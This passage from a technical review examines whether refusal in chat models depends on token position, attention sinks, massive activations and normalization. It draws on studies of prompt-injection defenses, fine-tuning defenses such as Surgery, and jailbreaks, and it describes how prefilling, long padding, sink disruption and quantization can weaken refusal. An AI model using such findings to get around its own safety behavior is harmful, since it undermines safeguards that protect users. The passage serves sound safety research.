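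Behavioral tests on released models give less support to a general rule that the earliest text takes priority. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two ways to format the same output, and varied the instructions' position, role and label separately. The table shows how often models followed the first instruction, as a share of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions. The ranges cover models of different sizes, with and without written reasoning.

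| Model family | Both in one user message | In separate messages | First in the system or developer message, against a later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

The advantage of coming first is strong within a message but much weaker between messages. In Qwen 3 it reverses: moving the developer's instruction after the competing one raised its success by 20 to 48 points. The role-separation study put both the inserted sentences and the task in the system message, so its result may partly reflect an advantage for the start of a message. But that advantage can't explain why shifting position IDs alone had an effect.

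The models in the table had not gone through the role-separation training, so their results neither replicate nor refute the original experiment. The results do show that obeying the earliest text is not a fixed property of transformers. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found large differences among eight models. Some used the system channel as a sign of authority, some were barely sensitive to it, and Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts.

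Training data can also produce the opposite positional shortcut. In an earlier defense called SecAlign, every simulated attack came at the end of the untrusted data, so a model could learn to identify attacks by their position. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, even when that was the user's legitimate request, and sometimes returned an empty reply. Putting about half of the attacks at the beginning of the data raised the share of ordinary tool-use tasks the model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%, while attack success on those tasks rose only from 0% to 1.9%.

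### Whether refusal depends on distance in the same way

Refusal of harmful requests probably depends less on closeness to the start. The authoritative text came first in every example of role-separation training, but in ordinary safety data, distance from the start doesn't help predict which requests to refuse, and neither does the presence of the template. A model could still fail to refuse at distances it rarely met in training, but that would be poor generalization, not a learned association between the start and harm. The equivalent of the role-separation experiment would shift only the position IDs of a harmful request and test whether the model still refuses.

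The closest published tests vary more than the distance from the start of the text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) placed harmful material at different points in text that a model had to process for a harmless task. Most of the models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, responded least safely when the material was in the middle, and were relatively unlikely to respond harmfully when it was at the end. If refusal simply weakened with distance from the start, harmful responses should have been most likely at the end. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna gave fewer harmful responses when the material was in the middle than when it was at the beginning, but only because they tended to skip the middle.

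Very long prompts can change refusal in either direction. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell steeply from about 80%, and GPT-5's stayed high. The padding came after the task, so the request stayed near the start of the prompt but was farther from the reply. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its loss of refusal was part of a general breakdown.

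## Attention sinks at the start of the sequence

Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the sequence, that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. They may help models mark the start of a text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the BOS token in a typical prompt. Because sinks are so large and constant, they are an obvious place to check whether refusal relies on them, but how refusal could use a sink depends on what the sink does.

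### Why softmax produces a sink

Because softmax weights must sum to one, an attention head has no way to attend to nothing. Suppose a head can look at ten tokens, none of them relevant, and scores them all 0. Each gets 10% of the weight, and the head adds an average of ten irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. Now suppose that the first token scores 5 and the other nine still score 0. The first token's weight is

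$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+9e^{0}} = \frac{148.4}{157.4} \approx 0.94,$$

and the other nine share the remaining 6%. What the head adds to the stream is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, that sum is small and the head does almost nothing.

The head attends to the sink by default, but any sufficiently relevant token overrides it. If one of the nine tokens scores 10, it takes more than 99% of the weight and the sink has little effect.

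Barbero and colleagues show a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In their sample text, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found the same pattern more generally in Llama-3-8B, where the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still receives high attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Gu and colleagues compare the attention sink to a bias term that stores surplus attention and contributes little to the output.

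They also tested whether softmax causes the sinks by training models with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and doesn't make the weights sum to one. No sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves a related result for a simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model puts non-negligible attention weight on an ordinary token where it should output zero, it has to shrink that token's value vector to almost zero. But then the token also contributes almost nothing at the trigger, where the average should include it. The model can avoid this by putting the weight on BOS, which the average never includes. As the model's error approaches zero, the weight on BOS must approach one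 at every position without the trigger.

If ReLU replaces softmax, all the weights can be zero at once, and Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task without any sink. The proof covers one artificial task and attention-only networks, and for networks with several layers it guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. It explains why a softmax model would benefit from an off switch, but not the purpose of every sink in a chat model.

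Some sinks do more than switch heads off. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied image models in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* and found two kinds of sink that look alike in a plot of attention weights. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting those vectors to zero changed little. Others had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, and removing their contribution changed the result.

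In a chat model, the first token comes before the request, so it could only pass the same information to later tokens whatever the request is. However, the amount of attention each head gives to the first token can vary with the request. Leong and colleagues measured this attention in Llama-2-7B and found that it rose for harmful requests.

### Keeping tokens apart

The main account of why sinks are useful comes from Barbero and colleagues, who argue that they limit the mixing of information between tokens. In a deep network or a long text, repeated blending by the attention layers can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

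$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar{\alpha}^{(1)}\,\bar{\alpha}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{\alpha}^{(L)}.$$

The sum covers every route information can take from $i$ to $j$, with one step per layer. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the attention weight for one step, added up over the heads, plus a fixed amount if the step stays at the same token. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. In the example with ten tokens, the sink cut the weight of each ordinary token from 10% to about 0.6%. Because the weights multiply, a route that moves between ordinary tokens twice would count about 250 times less.

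To check this, Barbero and colleagues changed single words in prompts for Gemma 7B, for example replacing "greatest" with "best". The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they left out BOS. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model always trained with BOS may malfunction in many ways without it. When they trained a small model with BOS always in the first position and then removed BOS, the loss on ordinary text rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

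Their other evidence is better. The formula suggests that sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total number of tokens, varying only the length of the texts. Sinks almost never formed at a length of 128 tokens but became much more common as the length rose to 2,048. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave BOS at least 80% of their attention rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

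Longer texts should also have stronger sinks for a simple arithmetic reason. With 999 irrelevant tokens instead of nine, a score of 5 gives the first token only 13% of the weight, and it would need a score of nearly 10 to get back to 94%. The two explanations are compatible, since a sink would limit mixing by switching heads off.

### The BOS token or the first position

In most prompts the BOS token comes first, so ordinary use can't show whether the sink depends on the token or its position. Studies from 2026 that separated the two found different results for different models.

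In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on the first position rather than on the token there. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version of the model. Tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Setting the BOS token's own embedding to zero preserved 99.7% of this attention, while replacing the first position's embedding with the second's preserved only 3.0% of it.

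The MLP in GPT-2's first layer turns the first token's position vector into a signal with a few very large entries, and a constant part of the later heads' queries aligns with that signal. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the processed signals of the first two positions, the first position kept only 6.2% of its usual attention. Many newer models have no such constant in their queries, and Llama models don't add position vectors at all, yet these models also form attention sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must form them in different ways.

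In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the BOS token from the input to newer models, so that an ordinary word came first. The table shows the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention.

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | Third layer onward, with BOS | Third layer onward, without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
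| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

The Llama models rebuild the sink on whatever token comes first, and they need only two layers to do it. Peng and colleagues trace this to the fact that the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single unmixed vector. Every later token gets a weighted average of several vectors, which partly cancel. If the value vectors have length one and any two of them have an average overlap of $\alpha^2$, the expected squared length of the output $c$ is

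$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ are the attention weights. For the first token the sum is 1, and so is the squared length. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions, the sum is 0.1, and with $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ the squared length is 0.55. The first layer of Llama-3.1-8B shows a difference of this kind, with an average output length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at a position 64 tokens later. The next MLPs amplify the difference into a very large vector (a massive activation) that points in almost the same direction for every input, and later heads can easily find it.

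Mistral needs the BOS token itself to form a sink. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues trained small models whose results suggest another possible reason. When every training text began with BOS, 91% of heads had a sink if the input included BOS, and almost none did if it was missing. When the training texts had no BOS, 65% of heads formed a sink on the first token. Mistral's sink could therefore depend on how its developers packed the training texts, as well as on the window.

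Losing the sink didn't hurt Mistral's predictions, at least on short texts. On passages of up to 64 tokens, its loss was 2.39 without BOS and 2.44 with it. This doesn't contradict the account based on mixing, since mixing should matter least in short texts.

The difference between Llama and Mistral matters for any test of refusal, because deleting BOS from the prompt would remove the sink almost entirely in Mistral but would not remove it in Llama. A Llama model that still refused after the deletion could therefore still be relying on a sink.

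### A defense built on sinks

Safety fine-tuning doesn't create sinks, though it could attach a behavior to them. Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear early in pretraining. They also compared four base models with their chat versions. In Llama-3-8B, 99.0% of heads had a sink before chat training and 98.9% had one after it. Mistral-7B changed the most, from 97.5% to 88.3%.

In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that safety and attention sinks are connected. They consider a company that fine-tunes a chat model on customer data, some of which may be harmful. To protect the model, the company keeps two datasets of harmful requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals.

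For each text $X$ of $T$ tokens, Liu and colleagues call the token that receives the most attention over all heads the sink token, $k$. The sink value of head $h$ is the average attention that the other tokens give it:

$$\alpha_h(X) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i\neq k} A_{h,k,i}(X),$$

where $A_{h,k,i}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $k$. Despite its name, this quantity has nothing to do with value vectors. The sink divergence of a head is its sink value on harmful answers, $X_m$, minus its sink value on refusals, $X_r$:

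$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r).$$

If a head puts 62% of its attention on the sink when the text contains a harmful answer and 58% when it contains a refusal, its divergence is 0.04.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the sign of this number separates the heads involved in learning harmful behavior, which have positive divergence, from the rest. Their method adds a penalty for positive divergence to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $f(w)$:

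$$\min_w \; f(w) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \max(0,\, d_h).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$, usually 300, sets the strength of the penalty. If three heads had values of 0.04, 0.01 and −0.03, the negative value would count as zero, so the average would be about 0.017 and the penalty 5. Training would push the first two values down and leave the third alone.

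They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the standard setting they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were grade-school math problems and 10% were harmful. They then measured the share of unsafe replies to new harmful requests and compared Surgery with six other defenses, including Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first tokens of the reply. The results for Llama on three benchmarks were:

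| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best other defense | Surgery | Gain over the best other defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27.60% | 14.80% | 8.90% | 5.90 points |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 20.75% | 9.50% | 11.25 points |
| SorryBench | 30.91% | 22.50% | 12.95% | 9.55 points |

Math accuracy was 68.5%, slightly higher than the 64.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. On BeaverTails, Surgery's gain over the best other defense was also 5.90 points in Qwen but only 1.30 in Gemma, where that defense scored better on math (80.4% against 77.1%). Surgery still cut Gemma's unsafe replies from 27.3% to 8.2%, so the gain was small mostly because the other defense also worked well.

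Surgery's advantage depends on the training settings. At ten times the usual learning rate, it left Llama with 23.3% unsafe replies and 6.2% math accuracy. A rival method, AsFT, did better, with 19.3% unsafe replies and 71.7% accuracy. At the usual rate, Surgery is a good defense, and it adds about three minutes to a training run of roughly eleven minutes.

### Whether the defense works because of sinks

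The evidence for the hypothesis is much weaker than the evidence for the method. Part of the evidence for the hypothesis is that more heads have positive divergence when more of the training data is harmful. But in models trained with one of the rival defenses, raising the harmful portion of the data from none to half increased the number of these heads only from 553 to 580. Llama's 8-billion-parameter models have 1,024 heads, so their share rose from 54% to 57%. More than half of the heads were on the "harmful" side even when the data contained no harmful examples.

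Liu and colleagues also disabled heads from each group by setting their outputs to zero, their only intervention on the heads of a finished model. According to the text, disabling more heads with positive divergence makes the model more harmful, and disabling more with negative divergence makes it less harmful. But according to the figure's caption, disabling more of the positive heads makes the model less harmful. The text is probably a slip, because the conclusion that follows it fits only the caption. Even so, zeroing a head removes everything it does, not just its attention to the sink. Liu and colleagues also describe no check for general damage to the model, which could reduce harmful answers too.

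It also isn't clear what the divergence measures. The requests are harmful in both collections, so the divergence reflects differences between the answers, which may include length and style as well as harm, rather than whether a head recognizes a harmful request. Gu and colleagues found that their sink measure tends to fall as texts get longer, and they compare models only on texts of equal length. Liu and colleagues mention no such control. If the refusals were shorter than the harmful answers, some of the divergence could come from the difference in length.

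The most telling comparison, in the paper's appendix, is with a second measure, harmful divergence, which uses the size of each head's output instead of its attention to the sink. Both measures split the heads into two groups of roughly equal size, but they place 508 heads, about half, in different groups. Two unrelated ways of dividing the heads in half would disagree about as often. If the sign of sink divergence picked out the heads that learn harm, another measure of harm should agree with it more often than chance.

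Yet a penalty on the second measure works nearly as well. At its best setting for safety, it reduced unsafe replies to 9.4% in Llama and 11.6% in Gemma, compared with 8.9% and 8.2% for Surgery. It also preserved math accuracy better in both models. Liu and colleagues take the remaining gap in safety as a reason to prefer sink divergence. But the similar results suggest that much of the benefit comes from something the two penalties share. Both use harmful answers and refusals throughout training and reward internal differences between them, which could help preserve refusal even if sinks play no part.

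When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, Llama still gave unsafe replies 5.5% of the time with Surgery and 15.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. Surgery can't have lowered the rate in this case by stopping the model from learning harmful examples, because the data contained none.

After training with Surgery, more than 96% of heads had negative divergence. This confirms that the penalty had its intended effect on the heads, but a regularizer can work for reasons other than the hypothesis behind it. Bach and Tran had the same problem when protecting randomly chosen words also made Llama 2 safer. An equally strong penalty that pushed the heads toward positive divergence would be a useful control. If it also protected the model, the direction of the change in sink attention couldn't explain the protection.

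### Whether refusal relies on sinks

Two other findings connect sinks with safety. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) links sinks to weakened refusal in several models. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that sinks can help knowledge return after a model has supposedly unlearned it.

Reliance on an incidental structure involves four claims, and the easiest to accept is that the sink is incidental. The first token is the same whatever the user asks, and nobody wants a model to refuse because of it.

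Information about harm can't be in the first token's own vector, but it may be in the amount of attention that heads give to that token. The shift in Llama-2-7B suggests that it is. Surgery's divergence is less direct evidence because it compares answers, not requests. Neither study fitted a probe to these attention weights and tested it on new requests, so the claim has only partial support.

There is also some evidence that refusal uses attention sinks. The ICML finding suggests that sinks can affect whether a model refuses, but a sink could disturb that decision without normally contributing to it. Surgery adds little evidence, since its penalty changes weights throughout the network.

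None of this work establishes that refusal relies on a sink. Showing that would require a model that answers harmful requests once its sink is removed but still handles ordinary requests well. This may be hard to show because heads throughout the network use the sink to switch themselves off, so removing it could disrupt many behaviors at once. The base Mistral model lost its sink without BOS but predicted short texts just as well, so a chat version would be a good candidate if its sink also disappears without BOS. Refusal in general doesn't require a sink, since *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also found a way to control refusal in RWKV-6, a model with no softmax attention.

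## Massive activations, normalization and register tokens

In many models, the token that serves as the attention sink also has massive activations, which are components of a token's vector that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations occur only in the intermediate layers and at a small number of tokens, always in the same few components and in nearly fixed proportions to each other. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed them when placed first in the text, so being first matters far more than what the token means. Periods and line breaks can also develop them.

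Massive activations come from one or two early layers, usually from the MLP. When a token's vector aligns with a particular direction, the MLP's output grows with the square of that alignment. The residual stream carries the large values forward until a late layer cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces massive activations in Qwen3-4B to a single layer.

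### What normalization does to the rest of the vector

Most current models normalize a token's vector before each attention module and MLP reads it. The usual method is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its components:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = w_j\,\frac{x_j}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \cdots + x_d^2}{d}}.$$

Here $x_j$ is one component of the vector, $r$ is the root mean square, $d$ is the number of components, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $w$ is a list of learned weights that rescale the components individually.

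Suppose a vector has 4,096 components, all of size 1. Its root mean square is 1, so normalization leaves it unchanged, ignoring $w$. If one component rises to 1,000, the root mean square becomes about 15.7. After normalization, the large component is about 64 and each of the others is about 0.064. If two tokens shared this large component but had opposite signs in all 4,095 others, their vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the next module would receive nearly the same input for both, even if the tokens had different meanings.

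The content is still in the residual stream, and a module with large enough weights could recover some of it. But a token with a massive activation is a poor place to store information about a request. If the last line break in the Llama 3 template had a massive activation, later layers would have trouble using that token to distinguish a request about bombs from one about books. Massive activations therefore seem unlikely to explain why information about harm collects in the template region.

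### A ready-made bias

A nearly constant vector could still be useful to safety training as a bias, a fixed quantity that a network adds regardless of its input. Sun and colleagues call these vectors "implicit parameters" because they act like part of the model rather than part of the text. When an attention head at the last position $T$ attends to the first token, that token contributes

$$A_{T,1}(x)\; W_O W_V\,\tilde{h}_1,$$

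where $A_{T,1}(x)$ is the attention weight, $\tilde{h}_1$ is the token's normalized vector, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. Everything except the attention weight is nearly the same for every request.

Fine-tuning could change this contribution with only small changes to the weights. In the example above, the large component is still 64 after normalization, so a change of 0.01 in a weight that multiplies it changes the result by 0.64. The same change to a weight that multiplies an ordinary component of size 1 would change the result by only 0.01. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning often amounted to adding a nearly constant vector, and changing the weights that multiply the large component would be an easy way to add one.

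However, only the attention weight could distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. Suppose the constant contributes 10 units along the refusal direction at full attention. If a head gives the first token 60% of its attention for a bomb request and 40% for a book request, the contributions are 6 and 4 units. Leong and colleagues found a shift in this direction in Llama-2-7B, but the sink's value vector is often so short that its contribution may not matter unless training enlarges it. No published experiment appears to show that safety training has this effect.

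### Whether sinks need massive activations

Any test of refusal that removes massive activations may also remove the attention sink, because in some models the sink depends on them. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first layer's MLP output at the BOS token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation no longer formed, and the share of heads with a sink fell to zero from its normal 85% to 100% in the layers where sinks form. But in Pythia 410M, the sinks survived the same kind of intervention.

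*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before attention sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations and attention sinks must occur together by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads.

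| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with normalization before each module | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each module | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A gate on each head that ignores the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
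| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalization greatly reduced the massive activations but left the sinks almost as common. Training only on later positions made sinks rarer and the massive activations ten times larger. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because of how developers design transformers, and that language modeling requires neither.

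This is compatible with the result from Llama 3 8B, because a trained model can depend on a structure that a differently designed model would never have needed. Similarly, refusal could depend on massive activations in Llama even if another model can refuse without them.

The gates give a head another way to switch itself off. A gate multiplies the head's output by a learned factor, and if that factor depends on the current vector, the head no longer needs a sink for unwanted attention. However, *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) concludes that gating can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. It argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink.

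Researchers also disagree about the purpose of massive activations. Earlier work, recounted in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), found that they don't form when a model has explicit learned biases in its attention, which suggests that they normally act as those biases. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) instead proposes that they regulate gradients during training. In its experiments, weakening the gradient through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but kept the attention sinks. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), giving a model a separate channel for temporary work did not remove massive activations, which is evidence against the idea that they form only because the model lacks such a channel.

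### Register tokens

If models use ordinary tokens as working space, developers could supply extra tokens for that use. Darcet and colleagues introduced such tokens, called register tokens, in 2024 for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. According to *OccamToken* (2026), Darcet's team had noticed that patches from uninformative parts of an image developed unusually large vectors. To remedy this, they added a few learned tokens that are the same for every image. Fesser and colleagues explain that the patches and registers attend to each other in every layer, and that the model discards the registers at the end. Some later methods add a register to a finished model without retraining it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that DINOv3, a recent vision model, includes four registers as standard.

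Language models have had similar tokens under other names. Researchers added memory tokens to the input as early as 2020, and later trained models with a dedicated sink token at the start. The survey also describes a learned prefix that absorbs outliers so the remaining activations are easier to compress. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that extra tokens of this kind take on the massive activations and seem to act as biases.

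A register's position determines whether it could affect refusal in the same way. A register before the request can supply only a constant, like the BOS token, but one after the request could collect information about harm. The closing template tokens come after the request and have little content of their own, so they may act as unintended registers. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found something similar in image generators that use a language model to process the prompt, where the chat-template tokens were the dominant attention sinks and served as registers for meaning. This makes the idea more plausible for chat models, but the image generators had no refusal behavior to test.

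### What quantization shows about refusal

No published study appears to have tested refusal by removing massive activations, tuning only the normalization weights, or adding register tokens. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) offers a proof that normalization can be a source of refusal failures, but the proof doesn't show how much normalization contributes to them in a given chat model. The nearest experimental evidence comes from quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

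Large values make quantization harder. Four bits give only 16 levels. If those levels cover the range from −1,000 to 1,000, they are about 133 apart, and all the components of size 1 round to the same value. If refusal depended on small components, large values could destroy it this way even if they played no part in refusal.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 chat models, quantizing only the cache that stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had refused before quantization, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so the whole model had broken down. Mistral's result is much better evidence than Qwen's that refusal can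 fail while ordinary prediction stays nearly intact.

To find out whether outliers were responsible, Xu and colleagues quantized one sensitive layer in two ways. The first used a single scale for all channels, the components of the keys and values, so the largest channel set the spacing for the rest. The second gave every channel its own scale. Their measure is the share of the damage that separate scales prevent:

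$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{refusals lost with one scale}}.$$

In DeepSeek-7B, the loss was 33.3% with one scale, and the PCR was 87.5%, so separate scales reduced the loss to about 4%. Xu and colleagues interpret a high PCR as a sign that safety information is in ordinary channels that the outliers damage. They expect a PCR below 30% if the safety information is in the outlier channels, but none of the 11 models had a PCR below 50%. The results therefore contain no clear case of refusal residing in outlier channels, and for most of the models they suggest that it resides in ordinary ones.

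The evidence is indirect because nobody identified the safety channels independently. Gemma's value of 100% also comes from a layer where quantization had removed only 5.4% of refusals. The outliers are key and value channels, so the result doesn't rule out a role for the massive activations in the residual stream.

Quantizing a model's weights can also change how often it refuses. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 4-bit quantization lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, even though this model kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the others. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and quantization and found that models that kept their quality did not reliably stay safe.

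One possible explanation is that any disturbance weakens refusal. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this by comparing rounding errors from quantization with random errors of the same size. The main shifts were in two small models. Quantization raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2% when the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were prefilled. It reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8% without a prefill, but the model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

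| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, shift in harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, shift in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The pattern of the error therefore matters, not just its size. Kaya did not test which weights were responsible. A useful next step would be to apply the rounding error only to the weights that create or read massive activations, then only to an equal number of other weights. If the first change reproduced most of the shift in refusal and the second did not, the case that outliers cause the shift would be much stronger.

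### Models with another way to switch heads off

Some newer models have a built-in alternative to the attention sink, which may offer a natural experiment. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families with 56 jailbreak techniques and four attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. They ranked the models by their worst results under the reasoning attacks, averaged over five datasets. The three safest were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and gpt-oss-120b.

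As Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe it, each attention head in gpt-oss has a learned sink term $b$, which takes part in softmax without belonging to any token:

$$A_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

With ten irrelevant tokens that score 0 and a sink term of 5, the tokens receive about 6% of the attention in total. The rest goes to the sink term, which adds nothing to the head's output, so the head can stay nearly inactive without attending to the BOS token.

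gpt-oss still has BOS sinks and massive activations, especially in the middle layers, so its safety isn't evidence about whether refusal needs an ordinary sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the sinks and activations persist because the learned term has no value vector. The term can absorb attention but can't add a bias, so the model may keep using the BOS token for that.

Qwen3-Next would be a better test if gated attention had removed its sinks, as it did in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but a ranking of replies can't establish that. The reasoning version's high rank also doesn't suggest that the architecture made it safer, because the ordinary version, built on the same base model, was much less safe and ranked below several models of conventional design, including Gemma 3 27B.

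A comparison within gpt-oss-120b also suggests that other factors matter more. Under the strongest prefilling attack, the model gave harmful answers to none of the AdvBench requests when it reasoned at length and to 35.2% when it did not. The network and its sink terms were the same both times. Li and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about architecture, because the developers' safety data and training methods differ too much.

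A fairer comparison would start with models like those Sun and colleagues trained, which differ in one design choice and predict text about equally well. Giving each model the same safety fine-tuning would show whether refusal is harder to learn, or easier to break, without massive activations or attention sinks.

### Testing an existing chat model

Testing whether refusal in an existing model relies on massive activations would take a different experiment. The usual form of activation patching wouldn't work, because the first token's vector is the same in the harmful and harmless runs and swapping the two changes nothing.

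Researchers could instead shrink the massive components and compare the effect with shrinking the same number of random components, a control that *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* used outside safety research. They would have to shrink the massive components a lot, because in the example with 4,096 components, halving the large one from 1,000 to 500 changes its normalized value only from 63.9 to 63.5. An experiment that stopped there could find no effect on refusal because it had barely changed the next module's input.

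A large cut might damage the whole model, so the test would also have to measure how well the model answers ordinary requests. A milder intervention might preserve this ability. Shi and colleagues masked the components of the attention input with the largest normalization weights, starting at the layer where massive activations arise. With this masking, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose slightly, from 53.8% to 54.3%. Repeating the experiment on harmful requests would be simple.

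The most specific test would undo only what chat training changed. In a model with a BOS token, researchers could compute what the first token contributes through each head in the base and chat versions. They could then run the chat model with the base model's contribution, scaled by the chat model's own attention weights. They could also restore the base model's normalization weights, which number only about 266,000 in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 components. If either change made the model answer harmful requests but left its other chat behavior intact, and random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, refusal would rely on the structure that was changed.

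## Evidence that refusal runs on the request's meaning and the network's main layers

A chat model's ordinary attention and MLP layers might be able to recognize a harmful request from its words and refuse it, without any special structure. The template tokens would then only be where the result is easiest to read. The imaginary Model A works this way. There is good evidence for this view, but much of it identifies the layers involved without showing which token positions they use.

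### Separate codes for harm and refusal

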